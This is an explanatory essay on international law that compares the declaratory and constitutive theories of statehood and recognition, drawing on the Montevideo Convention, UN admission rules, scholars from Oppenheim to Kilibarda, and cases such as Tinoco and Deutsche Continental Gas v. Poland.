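# Declaratory and constitutive theories of statehood and recognition in international law

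## What a state is in law and what the two theories claim

In international law a state is a legal person, which means it holds rights and owes duties in its own name, much as a company does under domestic law. Lawyers call this capacity international legal personality. Other bodies have some of it (the United Nations can sign treaties, for instance), but states have it in its fullest form and make most international law. Statehood is the legal status of being a state, together with the rights and duties that international law attaches to it.

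Nobody keeps an authoritative register of states, so when a province breaks away or an empire falls apart, each existing state has to decide for itself whether a new state has appeared. Recognition is the act of accepting that one has.

Lawyers have long disagreed about what recognition does. Under the declaratory theory, a state exists once it meets certain legal criteria, and recognition only acknowledges this. Under the constitutive theory, an entity becomes a state in law only through recognition by existing states. France and Brazil are states under either theory, since both meet every criterion and are widely recognized. The theories lead to different conclusions about places where hardly any states recognize a working government, and about places where dozens of states recognize a government that controls little of the land it claims.

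### What statehood brings

The most valuable benefit of statehood is protection. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids UN members to use force, or threaten to use it, against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. In the textbook chapter *States*, the legal scholar Alex Green writes that a state is also entitled to keep the territory that is lawfully its own and to administer it without wrongful interference from others. A region that lacks statehood has much less protection. The state it belongs to may send in police or troops to restore its authority there, within the limits of human rights law and the law of armed conflict.

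Statehood also brings a general power to make treaties without a special grant. It brings immunity, so the courts of one state ordinarily may not sit in judgment on the sovereign acts of another. It makes an entity eligible for international organizations that admit only states. Statehood also imposes duties. Certain Arab governments that deny recognition to Israel have long held it accountable under humanitarian and human rights law (Crawford (2019), in *Recognition of states and governments*).

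These benefits depend on other governments to different degrees. Neighbors can respect a state's territory by not intruding on it. Treaties and exchanges of ambassadors require a willing partner, and international law obliges no government to be one. Crawford bases much of his account on this distinction between a state's basic rights, which everyone must respect, and relations that each government may enter or decline.

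International law grants immunity to states as of right, but a national judge who has to decide whether a foreign body is a state will usually follow the judge's own government. English courts once refused immunity to ships of the "Provisional Government of Northern Russia" because Britain had not recognized it. In the United States, an entity that the executive does not recognize as a state ordinarily cannot sue. Judges have softened the rule where it would hurt ordinary people, and some English judges have given effect to private acts, such as marriages and divorces, under the laws of unrecognized authorities. Crawford warns against treating such rulings as proof that recognition creates states, since the judges are deferring to their own executive for reasons of domestic constitutional law. That seems right, but Crawford concedes that asserting statehood is "of little value" when no court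 will hear the entity and no government will deal with it.

### Recognition, governments, embassies and the UN

People use "recognition" loosely, and several of the things they mean by it have little to do with statehood.

Recognizing a state is different from recognizing its government. A government represents a state, and the state outlasts it. Green observes that very few states have formal diplomatic relations with the Taliban, yet there is little doubt that Afghanistan remains a state. The distinction mattered in the Tinoco arbitration of the 1920s. Federico Tinoco had seized power in Costa Rica and ruled for thirty months. Britain never recognized his regime but later brought claims based on concessions the regime had granted. The arbitrator, William Howard Taft, held that Tinoco's regime had nonetheless been the government of Costa Rica. He reasoned that non-recognition is usually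 good evidence that a regime lacks control, but is weaker evidence when the refusing governments object to how the regime came to power. In 1980 Britain announced that it would stop formally recognizing governments, but it appears to have made an exception for Libya's National Transitional Council, which gave the council access to Libyan accounts at English banks.

Recognition is also separate from diplomatic relations, and two states can recognize each other without having embassies. A government can recognize another state by implication, for example by concluding a bilateral treaty with it or formally opening diplomatic relations. Attending the same conference or joining the same multilateral treaty is not enough.

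A bare statement that "we do not recognize X" is therefore hard to interpret. Crawford borrows a list of five possible meanings from the lawyer Colin Warbrick. The government may be staying neutral on purpose, expressing political disapproval (which seems to imply that X is a state), judging that recognition would be premature or unlawful, judging that a treaty or customary rule forbids it, or obeying the Security Council. Crawford reads only one of the five as a definite denial that X is a state.

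The United Nations can admit states as members, but it says on its website that it has no authority to recognize states or governments because it is neither a state nor a government. Article 4 of the Charter opens membership to "peace-loving" states that accept the Charter's obligations and that the organization judges able to carry them out. The applicant writes to the Secretary-General and formally accepts those obligations. The Security Council then decides whether to recommend admission, which requires nine of its fifteen votes and no vote against from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). If the Council recommends the applicant, the General Assembly decides by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, under the United Nations' *Rules of procedure*, and an admitted state becomes a member on the day of the vote.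 If the Council makes no recommendation, the Assembly can send the application back to it but cannot admit the applicant on its own.

A single veto can keep an entity that meets every criterion of statehood out of the United Nations. The US Congressional Research Service's *Membership in the United Nations and Its Specialized Agencies* (2014) reports a common view among experts that each member's decision to admit a new state is largely political. That is reason enough not to equate statehood with UN membership, and the Charter's wording is another, because Article 4 requires an applicant to be a state already. Crawford adds the example of the two Koreas, which were admitted some 43 years after independence. Anyone who dates statehood from admission has to explain their status during those years. Admission is still evidence of statehood, and a member that refuses to recognize another member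 runs a legal risk if it ignores that member's basic rights.

### The Montevideo Convention

The criteria for statehood that lawyers usually have in mind come from the *Convention on Rights and Duties of States* (1933), now known as the Montevideo Convention. The Seventh International Conference of American States adopted it in Uruguay in December 1933. Most of the delegations came from former colonies whose independence European empires had once disputed, and many had a more recent grievance against the United States, whose marines were still occupying Haiti. Article 8 addressed that grievance by declaring that no state has the right to intervene in the internal or external affairs of another.

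Cordell Hull, the US Secretary of State, voted yes with a reservation. He declared that no government need fear American intervention "under the Roosevelt Administration", a promise that covered only that administration. He also regretted that the conference had not had time to prepare "interpretations and definitions of these fundamental terms", which lawyers have been supplying since.

Article 3 of the Montevideo Convention makes a state's political existence "independent of recognition by the other states". Even before it is recognized, a state may defend its integrity and independence, organize itself as it sees fit and legislate for itself. Under Article 4 a state's rights rest "upon the simple fact of its existence as a person under international law", whether or not it has the power to enforce them. Under Article 6 recognition "merely signifies" that the recognizing state accepts the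 other's personality, and it is unconditional and irrevocable. Governments have since withdrawn recognition, however, and lawyers still disagree about whether they may. These rules would appeal to a small republic, because if its existence depended on recognition by larger powers, those powers could threaten to withdraw it.

In Article 11 the parties undertook not to recognize territorial acquisitions or special advantages that a state obtains by force. Brazil and Peru accepted this in principle but recorded that it was not yet positive law fit for codification. Article 11 does not directly conflict with Article 3, since it concerns territory that an existing state has gained. But governments have also refused recognition in this way to entities that claimed to be new states, such as Manchukuo and Rhodesia. That practice is in tension with Article 3, because if recognition merely acknowledges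 what already exists, withholding it should change little.

Under Article 1 of the *Convention on Rights and Duties of States*, a state "should possess" a permanent population, a defined territory and a government. It should also have the capacity to enter into relations with other states. The Spanish text is firmer than the English. In the League of Nations' 1936 printing, it reads "debe reunir los siguientes requisitos" (must meet the following requirements).

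A state must have a population, meaning a more or less identifiable body of people who habitually live in its territory. The population can be of any size. Tuvalu, with roughly ten thousand inhabitants, is as much a state as India. The residents need not share a nationality beforehand, since the nationality of a new state follows from its creation.

A state must have some territory, but it need not be large or contiguous, and its borders can be in dispute. An arbitral tribunal held this in 1929, in a case between a German gas company and Poland. *The Making of States* (Cambridge University Press, 2024) quotes the tribunal's view that it is enough for the territory to have "a sufficient consistency" and for the state to actually exercise independent public authority over it. The UN admitted Israel in May 1949 while the extent of its territory was still contested.

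Lawyers read the *government* criterion as requiring effective government, meaning actual, independent control of a territory and its people. Green's more or less orthodox formula is general control to the exclusion of other entities, with some maintenance of law and order and some basic institutions. Democracy is not required. By this standard, "revolution and anarchy" kept Finland, which seceded from Russia in 1917, from becoming a state until May 1918.

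*Capacity to enter into relations* is the troublesome criterion. If it means the legal power to make treaties, it is circular, because statehood confers that power. If it means that other states are willing to deal with the entity, then recognition becomes a condition of statehood and the list no longer supports the declaratory theory. Green replaces it with relative political independence, which avoids both problems. An entity meets this test if no other state dominates it, either by claiming legal authority over it or in practice. An entity can use another state's facilities and still be independent. Liechtenstein, for example, uses Austrian prisons, and nobody doubts its independence. Britain's old claim that it could bind its Dominions to the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne without their permission, however, was domination in the sense this test uses.

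Nineteen states signed the Montevideo Convention, which entered into force on 26 December 1934 between the United States and the Dominican Republic. By November 2021 it had seventeen parties, all in the Americas. Argentina, Peru and the host country, Uruguay, had signed but not ratified it. A treaty binds only its parties, so the Convention as such does not bind Germany or Nigeria.

Lawyers still cite it everywhere. The American Society of International Law's reference entry, *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States*, says it is "generally regarded as the standard definition". Lawyers justify this by arguing that Article 1 restates a rule of customary law, which binds all states because they generally follow it and accept it as law. Green traces the criteria to custom, and in the gas company award a tribunal applied very similar criteria four years before the conference.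 This is a decent argument for treating Article 1 as custom, but it does not automatically extend to Article 3. One could accept the four criteria as custom and still hold that an entity which meets them does not become a state until it is recognized. A declaratory theorist who quotes Article 3 against a state outside the treaty therefore assumes the point in dispute, and needs to show from practice that states in general accept the article's rule.

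Some critics also doubt that these are the right criteria. Vijai Kumar (2024), in *Challenges Facing the Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States*, objects that they are rigid and leave little room for self-determination, the right of a people to decide its political status. Etone and Fellows, in *Shackled by Montevideo*, argue that the criteria systematically marginalize indigenous peoples. Green thinks the criteria were once decisive but no longer are. On this view, an entity that falls somewhat short on one of them may still become a state, while one that satisfies them all will probably fail to become a state if it arose through unlawful force or the subordination of much of its population.

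### Two claims about when legal personality begins

To compare the two theories, suppose an entity meets the criteria for statehood in year 1, State A recognizes it in year 5, and State B never does.

On the declaratory theory, the new entity is a state from year 1, for both A and B. A's recognition in year 5 may lead to embassies and treaties, but it adds nothing to the basic rights the new state already had, so there is no need to backdate it. If B invades the new state in year 3, B violates the prohibition on using force against another state.

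On the strict constitutive theory, the entity is a state for A from year 5 and never for B. Lawyers call a legal status opposable to a state if it can be relied on against that state, so the entity's statehood is opposable to A but not to B. If B invades in year 3, it may well break other rules, but on this theory it does not violate the rights of a state, because the entity is not a state for B. Another version of the theory avoids this relativity by letting statehood begin for everyone at once, when enough states have recognized the entity or when the UN has admitted it. This version has to specify how many recognitions are enough and from which states, or what procedure decides the matter.

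Hardly anyone defends the extreme versions of either theory now. According to Green, present-day declaratory theorists usually treat recognition as evidence of statehood, because they think existing states are primarily responsible for identifying new ones. Constitutive theorists often hold that wide recognition can be sufficient for statehood but is not always necessary. Green takes a position between the two. He thinks recognition can help create a state, but only where the facts already support a plausible claim to statehood, and that it matters most when one of the criteria is in doubt.

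Moderate versions of the two theories still disagree, I think, about whether recognition can ever change whether an entity is legally a state while the facts stay the same. A declaratory theorist has to say no, however much weight recognition carries as evidence. This technical question reflects a larger one, which the jurist Chen called a "fundamental cleavage", about whether states are the ultimate source of international rights and duties or whether a system of law above them determines those rights and duties.

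### Testing the theories on cases

Most states met the criteria for statehood and received recognition at about the same time, so they don't help us decide between the two theories. The informative cases are entities that, at least for a time, met the criteria without being recognized or were recognized without meeting the criteria. For each one, we can compare what each theory predicts with how states and courts treated the entity.

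| Situation | Expected on the declaratory theory | Expected on the constitutive theory |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met, almost no recognition | A state: others may not invade it, and may hold it to its duties | No state, or a state only for its few recognizers |
| Wide recognition, criteria not met | No state yet: the recognition was premature | A state, from the date of recognition |
| Criteria met, existing states divided | One answer for everybody | Different answers for different states, or an answer that depends on a threshold |

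Some kinds of conduct are better evidence than others. A missing embassy proves nothing, because diplomatic relations are optional under both theories. Rulings by national courts prove little, for the reason Crawford gives. How a government treats the basic rights of an entity it refuses to recognize is stronger evidence. For example, it may claim to be free to annex the entity's territory, or accuse the entity of breaking rules that bind only states. It also matters whether an international tribunal enforces duties that date from before recognition.

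Even then, a determined theorist can usually redescribe the results to fit their theory. For example, some governments held Israel to international law while refusing to recognize it, which seems to support the declaratory theory. A constitutive theorist can reply that these governments tacitly recognized Israel, at least for that purpose, by making legal claims against it. Article 7 of the Montevideo Convention does allow tacit recognition, but it requires an act that implies the *intention* of recognizing, and these governments disclaimed any such intention. The reply therefore works only if any legal dealing counts as recognition. That would protect the constitutive theory from this kind of counterexample but leave it with little content.

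The genocide case that Bosnia brought against Yugoslavia at the International Court of Justice is harder to count for either theory. Yugoslavia argued that the claim was inadmissible because the two had not recognized each other at the time of the events. The Court answered that they had since done so in the Dayton Accord, so any defect was procedural and Bosnia could cure it by filing again over the same events. Crawford reads this as at least tacit acceptance of the declaratory view. It is fairly good evidence for that view, because if Bosnia's rights against Yugoslavia had begun only with recognition, a new claim about earlier events should have failed too. A defender of the constitutive theory could reply that recognition works retroactively, as British and American courts have sometimes held, although Crawford denies that international law has any such rule. Another possible reply is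 that many other states had recognized Bosnia by then and the UN had admitted it, which would be enough on the collective version of the constitutive theory. The case therefore counts against strict relative statehood but not against the collective version.

Declaratory theorists can also adjust their theory to fit difficult cases. When an effective government fails to win acceptance as a state, they can add a criterion that it does not meet, such as lawful origin. They may be right to add it, but they need support for it beyond the case that prompted it. When a barely functioning government does win acceptance, they can lower the standard of effectiveness. The Congo became independent of Belgium in 1960 and soon had several secession movements, widespread violence and Belgian troops still in the country. Other states quickly recognized it anyway. It is hard to see how the Congo met the standard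 that delayed Finland's statehood until 1918.

There are at least three possible explanations. The bar for effective government may be very low, at least when nobody contests independence. Recognition may have made up for the control that the new government lacked, which is how Green is inclined to treat such cases. Or Belgium's consent may have made the difference, by removing the only rival with a legal claim to the territory. We cannot tell from the Congo which of the last two is right, because consent and recognition came at the same time. To separate them, we need a case in which the parent state objected, the new government controlled only part of its territory, and other states recognized it anyway.

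## The arguments for each theory, from Oppenheim to today

Lawyers first chose between the theories based on what they believed about where legal duties come from, and hard cases like the Congo entered the dispute later. The declaratory view is older. Kilibarda (2024), in *Recognition of States in International Law*, finds it in eighteenth- and early nineteenth-century writers such as Vattel, who treated statehood as a fact that did not depend on recognition. The constitutive theory spread in the second half of the nineteenth century, when lawyers were trying to explain how law that had developed among the Christian states of Europe came to cover other countries. Its defenders held that a state could exist as a political fact but had no rights or duties under international law until existing states recognized it.

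### Oppenheim's argument from consent

Lassa Oppenheim, a German-born jurist who taught at Cambridge, gave the constitutive theory its best-known formula in his treatise *International Law*: a state becomes an international person "through recognition only and exclusively" (1955 edition, quoted by the lawyer William Worster).

The formula rests on the view that international law binds states only because they consent to it. Hersch Lauterpacht, who edited that edition of the treatise but rejected much of this reasoning, explains it in *Recognition of States in International Law* (1944). Under the consent view, a new state cannot acquire rights simply by meeting certain criteria, because every existing state would then acquire matching duties, such as the duty not to invade it, without having agreed to them. An existing state therefore owes the new state nothing until it agrees to, and it agrees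 by recognizing the new state. Since states are free to withhold consent, they never have to recognize a new state.

Oppenheim's argument requires states to consent to each new state separately, which is doubtful because a state can consent in advance to a general rule. A driver who accepts the traffic code owes duties to people who will get their licenses next year. Similarly, governments that signed the UN Charter promised not to use force against *any* state, without listing which ones. A follower of Oppenheim can reply that "any state" means any state the signatory has recognized, but the Charter contains no such limit, so that reply depends on reading the theory into the treaty. The argument was stronger when Oppenheim first published it in 1905, because no general treaty then banned the use of force.

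Lauterpacht's own objection was to what the theory permits, which he compared to the old law of war. Before the 1928 treaty renouncing war, detailed rules governed even minor reprisals between states, yet any state could escape them by declaring war, and could then lawfully conquer and annex its neighbor. Discretionary recognition leaves a similar loophole. A government must respect the independence of other states in detail, but it can avoid the whole obligation toward a state by declining to recognize it, or possibly by withdrawing recognition it has already given.

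Chen's *The International Law of Recognition* (1951) argues that the constitutive theory, held consistently, ends in denying that international law binds anyone. A constitutive theorist can reply that a state which has recognized another must stand by its decision. But this requires a rule that binds the state even after it changes its mind, so the rule cannot depend on the state's continuing consent. If one such rule exists, it is hard to see why another could not protect new states from the start.

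### Kelsen's argument from the need to establish facts

Hans Kelsen, the Austrian legal theorist, reached the constitutive theory without relying on consent. Kelsen (1941), in *Recognition in International Law*, begins by objecting that lawyers use the word "recognition" for two entirely different acts. Kunz (1950) summarizes the distinction in *Critical Remarks on Lauterpacht's "Recognition in International Law"*. In the political act, a government declares that it is willing to deal with a new state, which it is free to do or not. In the legal act, a government establishes that an entity meets international law's requirements for statehood.

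Kelsen thought the legal act of recognition was constitutive because of how he believed all law works. In his view, law attaches consequences only to facts that a competent authority has established by a prescribed procedure, never to "naked facts". A thief, for example, goes to prison only after a court has found at trial that he stole something. International law attaches rights to being a state, so somebody must likewise establish that an entity is one. Because no central authority has general power to decide this, each existing state makes the finding for itself. Until an existing state has done so, the entity is not legally a state in relation to it. Kelsen added that existing states have the power to recognize new ones but no obligation to do so.

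Kunz, who counted himself and Lauterpacht among Kelsen's intellectual descendants, points out that Kelsen had held the opposite view in the 1920s, reasoning that recognition by other states is only declaratory because international law sets the conditions for a state's existence. Kelsen later added the requirement that an authority establish the facts.

The later argument proves less than Kelsen wanted. Nobody can punish a thief before a court's verdict, but he already had a duty not to steal, and the court finds that he broke it when he stole. Similarly, the absence of a world court might explain why nobody can officially hold a state liable for attacking a neighbor it does not recognize, but it does not show that the state was free to attack. Kelsen's substitute for a court is also strange, because a judge is normally not one of the parties, whereas here the state whose duties are in question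 decides whether it has any. Kelsen could answer that a primitive legal order with no central institutions works this way, and that would be a fair description of how disputes often go.

### What happens when C attacks E

An example makes the difficulties with the constitutive theory easier to see. Suppose E has a settled population, a territory, and a government that runs it independently. States A and B recognize E. State C does not, and its army crosses the border to annex one of E's provinces.

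Under the declaratory theory, C violates the prohibition on the use of force, owes E reparation, and cannot lawfully acquire the province. E may defend itself and ask A and B for help. E has the same duties toward C, so C would have the same claims if E had invaded first.

Under the strict constitutive theory, C violates none of E's rights as a state, although it may still owe something to the people who live in E. Lauterpacht, for example, allows an unrecognized community the rights that existing states have expressly conceded or that "compelling rules of humanity and justice" support.

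Now suppose A sends troops to help E. International law lets a state help defend another state that is under attack and asks for help. A regards E as a state, so in its view it is acting lawfully. C sees no state to defend, so in its view A has attacked its army without justification. A and C recognize each other and owe each other a duty not to use force, which each accuses the other of breaking. On the strict theory, each accusation is correct from the standpoint of the state making it. A court would have to choose a standpoint to decide the case.

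Lauterpacht called relative statehood a "grotesque spectacle", and Kunz complained of the absurdity of an entity that exists and does not exist at once. But relative statehood is not a logical contradiction, because many legal relations hold between some parties and not others. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and I can owe a debt to you without owing one to your neighbor. Suppose A and B recognize E, but C does not. If the question were whether C must accept E's ambassador, relativity would be harmless. It is a problem for the prohibition on force, which is meant to restrain hostile states, because hostile states are the least likely to have recognized each other. A prohibition that protects E against its friends A and B, but not against C, is of little use to E.

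The collective version of the theory avoids relativity, but Crawford asks how many states must recognize E before it counts as a state for everyone. Two is presumably too few, so E would not be a state even for A and B, and A's troops would have no state to defend. If the threshold is fifty, the fiftieth government to recognize E changes the legal position of all the others, including those that voted against E or never considered it. No treaty gives a number, and no theorist has derived one from Oppenheim's premises or Kelsen's. Both arguments lead naturally to the relative version, since each state gives consent or establishes the facts only for itself.

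The constitutive theory also has trouble explaining how the first states gained their legal status. State A's recognition of a new entity E has legal effect only if A is already a state in law. Under the theory, A became one because earlier states recognized it, and those states needed recognition from still earlier ones. Eventually we reach states that no legally existing state had recognized. If they were states anyway, then facts were enough to make them states, and the theory's defenders need to explain why facts are not enough for E. The first two states could not have solved this by recognizing each other, because each would have needed legal status before its recognition could count.

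The best reply to the regress is that the old European states had dealt with one another as legal equals for so long that nobody needed to find a first recognition, and they later admitted others to an existing system. That stops the regress, but it means the founders owe their status to history while every other state depends on the founders' approval. Kilibarda also asks whether a new state has to treat existing states as states if it has not recognized them. If duties come only from consent, a new state should owe an existing one nothing until the new state recognizes it.

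Under the constitutive theory, if E is not a state for C, then C also cannot hold E to the obligations of a state. E could shell a city in C without breaking the rule against attacking another state. The Italian jurist Cavaglieri conceded that the theory leaves a new state outside the law until it is recognized, and Kunz thought Lauterpacht's only answer to this problem was to predict that "things will not be so bad". In practice, governments do make legal claims against states they do not recognize. Crawford treats the Arab claims against Israel as one instance of this common practice.

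### The case for the declaratory theory

Declaratory theorists' favorite judgment is *Deutsche Continental Gas-Gesellschaft v. Polish State* (1929), in which the Mixed Arbitral Tribunals established that a state's borders can be unsettled. A German law journal printed the French text as Tribunal Arbitral Mixte Germano-Polonais (1931).

The company, from Dessau, owned property in the formerly Russian part of Poland. A Polish committee decided to liquidate it in December 1923, and the company sued, at first for about 14 million gold marks. The Treaty of Versailles allowed the Allied powers, including Poland, to liquidate German property on their territories. The company argued that when the treaty took effect, on 10 January 1920, Poland's only legal territory was what Germany was ceding to it that day. Russia had not yet ceded the rest, and nobody had fixed its borders.

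The tribunal rejected this. It found that the Polish state existed in fact by the end of 1918, with roughly the territory of the old Congress Poland and western Galicia, and an independent government whose authority was growing slowly but steadily. Many powers officially recognized Poland in the first months of 1919, but the tribunal held that a state exists by itself and that recognition is "non pas constitutive, mais simplement déclarative" (not constitutive, but merely declaratory). It also held that the Allies had not wronged Russia by recognizing Poland before Russia did.

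The judgment is good evidence of what lawyers thought in 1929, but the case did not really test the declaratory theory. The tribunal based its famous sentence on the opinion of the great majority of writers and did not survey what states had done. It also observed that Germany had fully recognized Poland by signing the peace treaty with it in June 1919. A constitutive theorist would therefore agree that Poland was a state in relation to Germany by January 1920. The judgment would be stronger evidence if Germany had refused recognition throughout and the tribunal had still enforced Poland's rights against it.

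Chen tried to supply the missing survey. Besides arguing that the constitutive theory undermines the binding force of law, he concluded that state practice and court decisions lean strongly toward the declaratory view. His material came mostly from Britain and the United States. J. L. Brierly, the Oxford professor who wrote the foreword, praised the book but admitted that the evidence is "often conflicting or indecisive". Kunz also cites American judges, including one who wrote of Soviet Russia that recognition "does not create the state". Kunz gives these and other rulings by national courts more weight than they deserve.

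Crawford begins his general theory by comparing disputes over statehood with disputes over land. When two states claim the same territory, a tribunal examines all the relevant conduct on both sides, and one state's statement that it does not "recognize" the other's title usually carries very little weight. Crawford thinks lawyers lose this sense of perspective when the existence of a state is in dispute. In his account, an act of recognition normally records the recognizer's judgment that an entity is a state and also opens the way to optional relations such as embassies. He denies that the second function makes recognition a condition of statehood, though some writers call recognition "constitutive" because of it.

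Crawford also argues from principle that the constitutive theory must be wrong, because states clearly cannot abolish, by their own independent judgment, powers that international law gives to other states. This argument is not persuasive as it stands, because it assumes that unrecognized E already has powers for C to abolish, which a constitutive theorist denies. He makes a stronger objection when he asks whether C's refusal to recognize E entitles it to annex E's territory. Few people are willing to say yes, and a theory that permits the annexation needs a better argument than Oppenheim's or Kelsen's.

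#### Who decides whether the criteria are met?

The main objection to the declaratory theory comes from the sound part of Kelsen's argument. International law may contain criteria for statehood, but someone has to decide whether they are met. C can accept the declaratory theory and still say that E's government is a puppet, or that it controls only the capital, while A and B disagree. Unless some court has jurisdiction, nobody can settle the dispute authoritatively, and C will act on its own view. It is then unclear what difference the declaratory theory has made.

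Suppose state C refuses to recognize entity E as a state. On the declaratory theory, C can be wrong, because it is making a claim about population, territory and control that others can check. On the strict constitutive theory, C cannot be mistaken about E's status in relation to C, because its decision determines that status. If C attacks E, the declaratory theory allows a tribunal to find later that E was a state all along and that C broke the law. Other governments can reach the same conclusion in the meantime, and may decide to help E or impose sanctions on C.

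This answer works well when the facts are clear, but less well when the criteria are vague. Suppose E's government controls about two-thirds of its territory and pays its soldiers with money from A. Lawyers who agree on these facts may still disagree about whether E is independent and effective *enough*. The American jurist Philip Jessup proposed that the United Nations adopt definite criteria by treaty or declaration. Kunz thought this unnecessary because general international law already set out the requirements. Jessup's proposal would have narrowed the dispute, but someone would still have had to apply the new criteria. Borderline cases arguably have no answer until other states give one, and the argument that recognition has legal effect is strongest in these cases.

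Kunz argued that independence is a requirement for statehood, and that no number of recognitions can supply it if it is missing. Croatia and Bosnia, which Christian Hillgruber and Jure Vidmar have discussed at length, are difficult cases for his view because other states recognized them before their governments had effective control. Kunz was also confident that effectiveness validates a new state, but the governments of Manchukuo, Rhodesia and Transkei, which Stefan Talmon has studied, had control and could not obtain recognition.

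### Lauterpacht's duty to recognize

Lauterpacht accepted Kelsen's premise that someone must establish the facts, but he denied that existing states may do so as they please. He argued that they have a duty to recognize any community that meets the conditions of statehood. They act as organs of international law, in place of an impartial tribunal until one exists. In his view, recognition is declaratory of the facts, since the government finds that the conditions are present, and constitutive of the legal relationship, since full rights and duties between the two states begin with that finding. In *Recognition of States*, Herbert Briggs (1949) describes such an act as "legal" in two senses, because international law requires existing states to perform it and because it legally creates a new subject of international law.

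Lauterpacht thought the usual declaratory view was inconsistent. Its supporters say that a new state has many of the rights of statehood before anyone recognizes it, but also that nobody has a duty to recognize it. The new state can therefore demand the main consequences of recognition but not recognition itself. Crawford's distinction between respecting a state's rights and formally recognizing it answers this objection fairly well. Other states must respect the new state's territory, and in that limited sense must "recognize" it as a state, but they need not make a public announcement or send an ambassador.

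Lauterpacht cited the law on *premature* recognition as evidence of the duty. Most lawyers agreed that a state wrongs the parent state if it recognizes a secession while the parent still has a real chance of winning. John Quincy Adams, the US Secretary of State, accepted this in 1823 when he explained why his government had not recognized Spain's American colonies earlier. He reasoned that recognition would have prejudged the question the war was about as long as Spain was fighting with even a remote prospect of success. In the example of E, A and B may themselves have broken the law by recognizing E if it is a province of C and the outcome of its rebellion is still in doubt.

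Lauterpacht saw reason to think that if the law forbids recognition when the conditions are absent, it also governs recognition when they are present. Kunz gave the good reply that rules about when a state may recognize another do not imply that it ever must. A citizen may have a right to vote but no duty to, and the law can still punish him for voting illegally. The rule against premature recognition also does not cover states like India and Pakistan, which became independent with the consent of the former ruler.

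Kunz also had the stronger argument about practice. Lauterpacht conceded that states had not uniformly followed or clearly perceived his principles, and that most writers disagreed with him, but he believed that most state practice supported him. Kunz replied that this "practice of states" consisted of British and American practice, and that even those two governments' practice did not support Lauterpacht. The United States withheld recognition from an effective Soviet government for years, and nobody treated this as a breach of international law. In 1948 it recognized Israel within hours of the declaration of independence, while Britain refused, saying that Israel did not meet the basic criteria. It is hard to believe that both governments were judging the same facts impartially. When Syria objected to the American decision, Warren Austin, the US representative at the UN, answered that no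 country on earth could question the sovereignty of the United States in making it.

#### What is left of the duty without a tribunal

Suppose Lauterpacht was right about the law anyway, and C failed in a duty to recognize E. On his account, C's invasion still would not violate E's full rights as a state, because those rights begin between C and E only when C recognizes E. By breaking the duty to recognize, C would have kept itself free of the much more serious duty not to invade, which would defeat the purpose of the theory.

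Crawford says that a constitutive theory which depends on a duty to recognize becomes the declaratory theory seen from another angle. Suppose state C breaches that duty by not recognizing a new entity, E. If C cannot benefit from its own breach, we must treat it as though it had recognized E when it should have. E then has its rights from the moment it meets the criteria for statehood, whatever C does. Crawford adds that the duty seems to be owed to E itself, so E must already have enough legal personality to hold a right against C.

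A tribunal could rescue some of the theory by ordering C to recognize E, or by making the finding on C's behalf if C refused. Recognition would then work somewhat like a court's verdict. Lauterpacht knew that no such body existed, and he wanted states to act as judges in the meantime. Jessup remarked that without machinery to enforce it, a duty to recognize would give a new state "slight satisfaction". That is true, but it is equally true of many duties that international lawyers accept. The more serious problem is that C decides both whether E qualifies and whether C has acted in good faith. Without a tribunal, Lauterpacht's duty is mainly a standard for criticism. We can ask a government for reasons connected with E's population, territory and control, and object when the real reason is the price of a naval base.

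### Can recognition both declare and constitute?

The political theorist Eva Erman treats declaring and constituting as two things that practices of recognition do, whereas most lawyers have treated them as rival descriptions of a single act. A single act can do both. When a medical board licenses a surgeon, it states that she already has certain skills and gives her a new right to operate. The board could be mistaken about her skills, and the license would still be valid until someone revoked it.

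Lauterpacht's formula gives recognition both a declaratory and a constitutive role, and so does Crawford's distinction between judging that an entity is a state and opening formal relations with it. They disagree about what recognition creates. For Crawford, it creates only optional relations, so C has violated E's rights. For Lauterpacht, it creates the rights of statehood, so C's position depends on how we treat its unlawful refusal to recognize E. A view like Erman's can show that neither theory has to be completely wrong, but we cannot use it to determine what C owes E until we specify which rights depend on recognition.

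Worster reaches a similar position from the facts. He thinks the declaratory theory concentrates on a state's internal situation and the constitutive theory on its external rights, so each is incomplete. He also argues that the internal situation and external rights affect each other, since a group that acquires rights may become more cohesive and begin to develop its own political life. This seems plausible. If A recognizes E, E may be able to borrow money and buy weapons, and within a year its government may control more districts.

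But a declaratory theorist can agree with all of this. On that theory, E becomes a state when its government becomes effective, whether because of an oil discovery or A's recognition. Recognition would be constitutive in the sense that matters here only if it changed E's legal status while E's control stayed the same. Worster believes practice may be moving toward this constitutive role. He cites very small states whose rights became clearer when other states recognized them and the UN admitted them, and aspiring states that powerful governments were able to block. We would also expect the first group's experience if recognition were good evidence of statehood. The second group is more interesting, but we would need to know whether the powerful governments prevented statehood or only kept an existing state out of the UN.

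### Kilibarda's mixed theory

Kilibarda proposes asking whether C has to *treat* E as a state, rather than whether E is one in the abstract. Lawyers call this the question of opposability, and he takes it from a French thesis that Jean Charpentier published in 1956. Charpentier concluded that recognition has no bearing on whether statehood is opposable, but Kilibarda thinks recognition is sometimes decisive.

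Kilibarda distinguishes a state as a material fact from the legal status that other states must respect. E may exist as a state in fact without having that status in relation to C, so he looks for a particular rule that would require C to respect it. If both are members of the United Nations, the Charter supplies one. If E's people had a right to their own state under the principle of self-determination, that may supply another, although he leaves open for later chapters whether the right makes the new state opposable directly or only entitles the people to create it. If such a rule exists, C is bound whether or not it recognizes E, and recognition is declaratory. Otherwise, C is free to choose its legal relations, and recognition is constitutive between the two because only recognition can make E's statehood opposable to C.

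According to Kilibarda, the constitutive answer is the legal default, but some special rule applies to most new states today, so recognition is usually declaratory in practice. The default matters mainly for a secession without the parent state's consent, UN membership or a right to self-determination. If states A and B recognize such a secession, E, they have to treat it as a state, but state C, which has not recognized E, does not have to. If the UN later admits E, C has to treat it as a state from that day, even if C voted against admission.

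His own example is Bangladesh, which broke away from Pakistan in 1971. He says that UN membership prevented Pakistan from denying Bangladesh's statehood even before Pakistan recognized it. But Pakistan recognized Bangladesh in February 1974, before the UN admitted it that September. Israel is a better example of the rule, because after the UN admitted it in 1949, the Charter still bound the Arab members that refused to recognize it in their dealings with it.

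The mixed theory has advantages over Oppenheim's. It addresses the question a foreign ministry's lawyer has to answer, and it explains how a state can be bound toward a neighbor it refuses to recognize. It also doesn't need to specify how many recognitions make a state. But it leaves statehood relative in the secessions over which states are most likely to fight. Kilibarda acknowledges that existing law does not establish how to classify an armed conflict between two states when the statehood of one is not opposable to the other, and that he can offer only assumptions and suggestions on this point. C's invasion of E is such a conflict.

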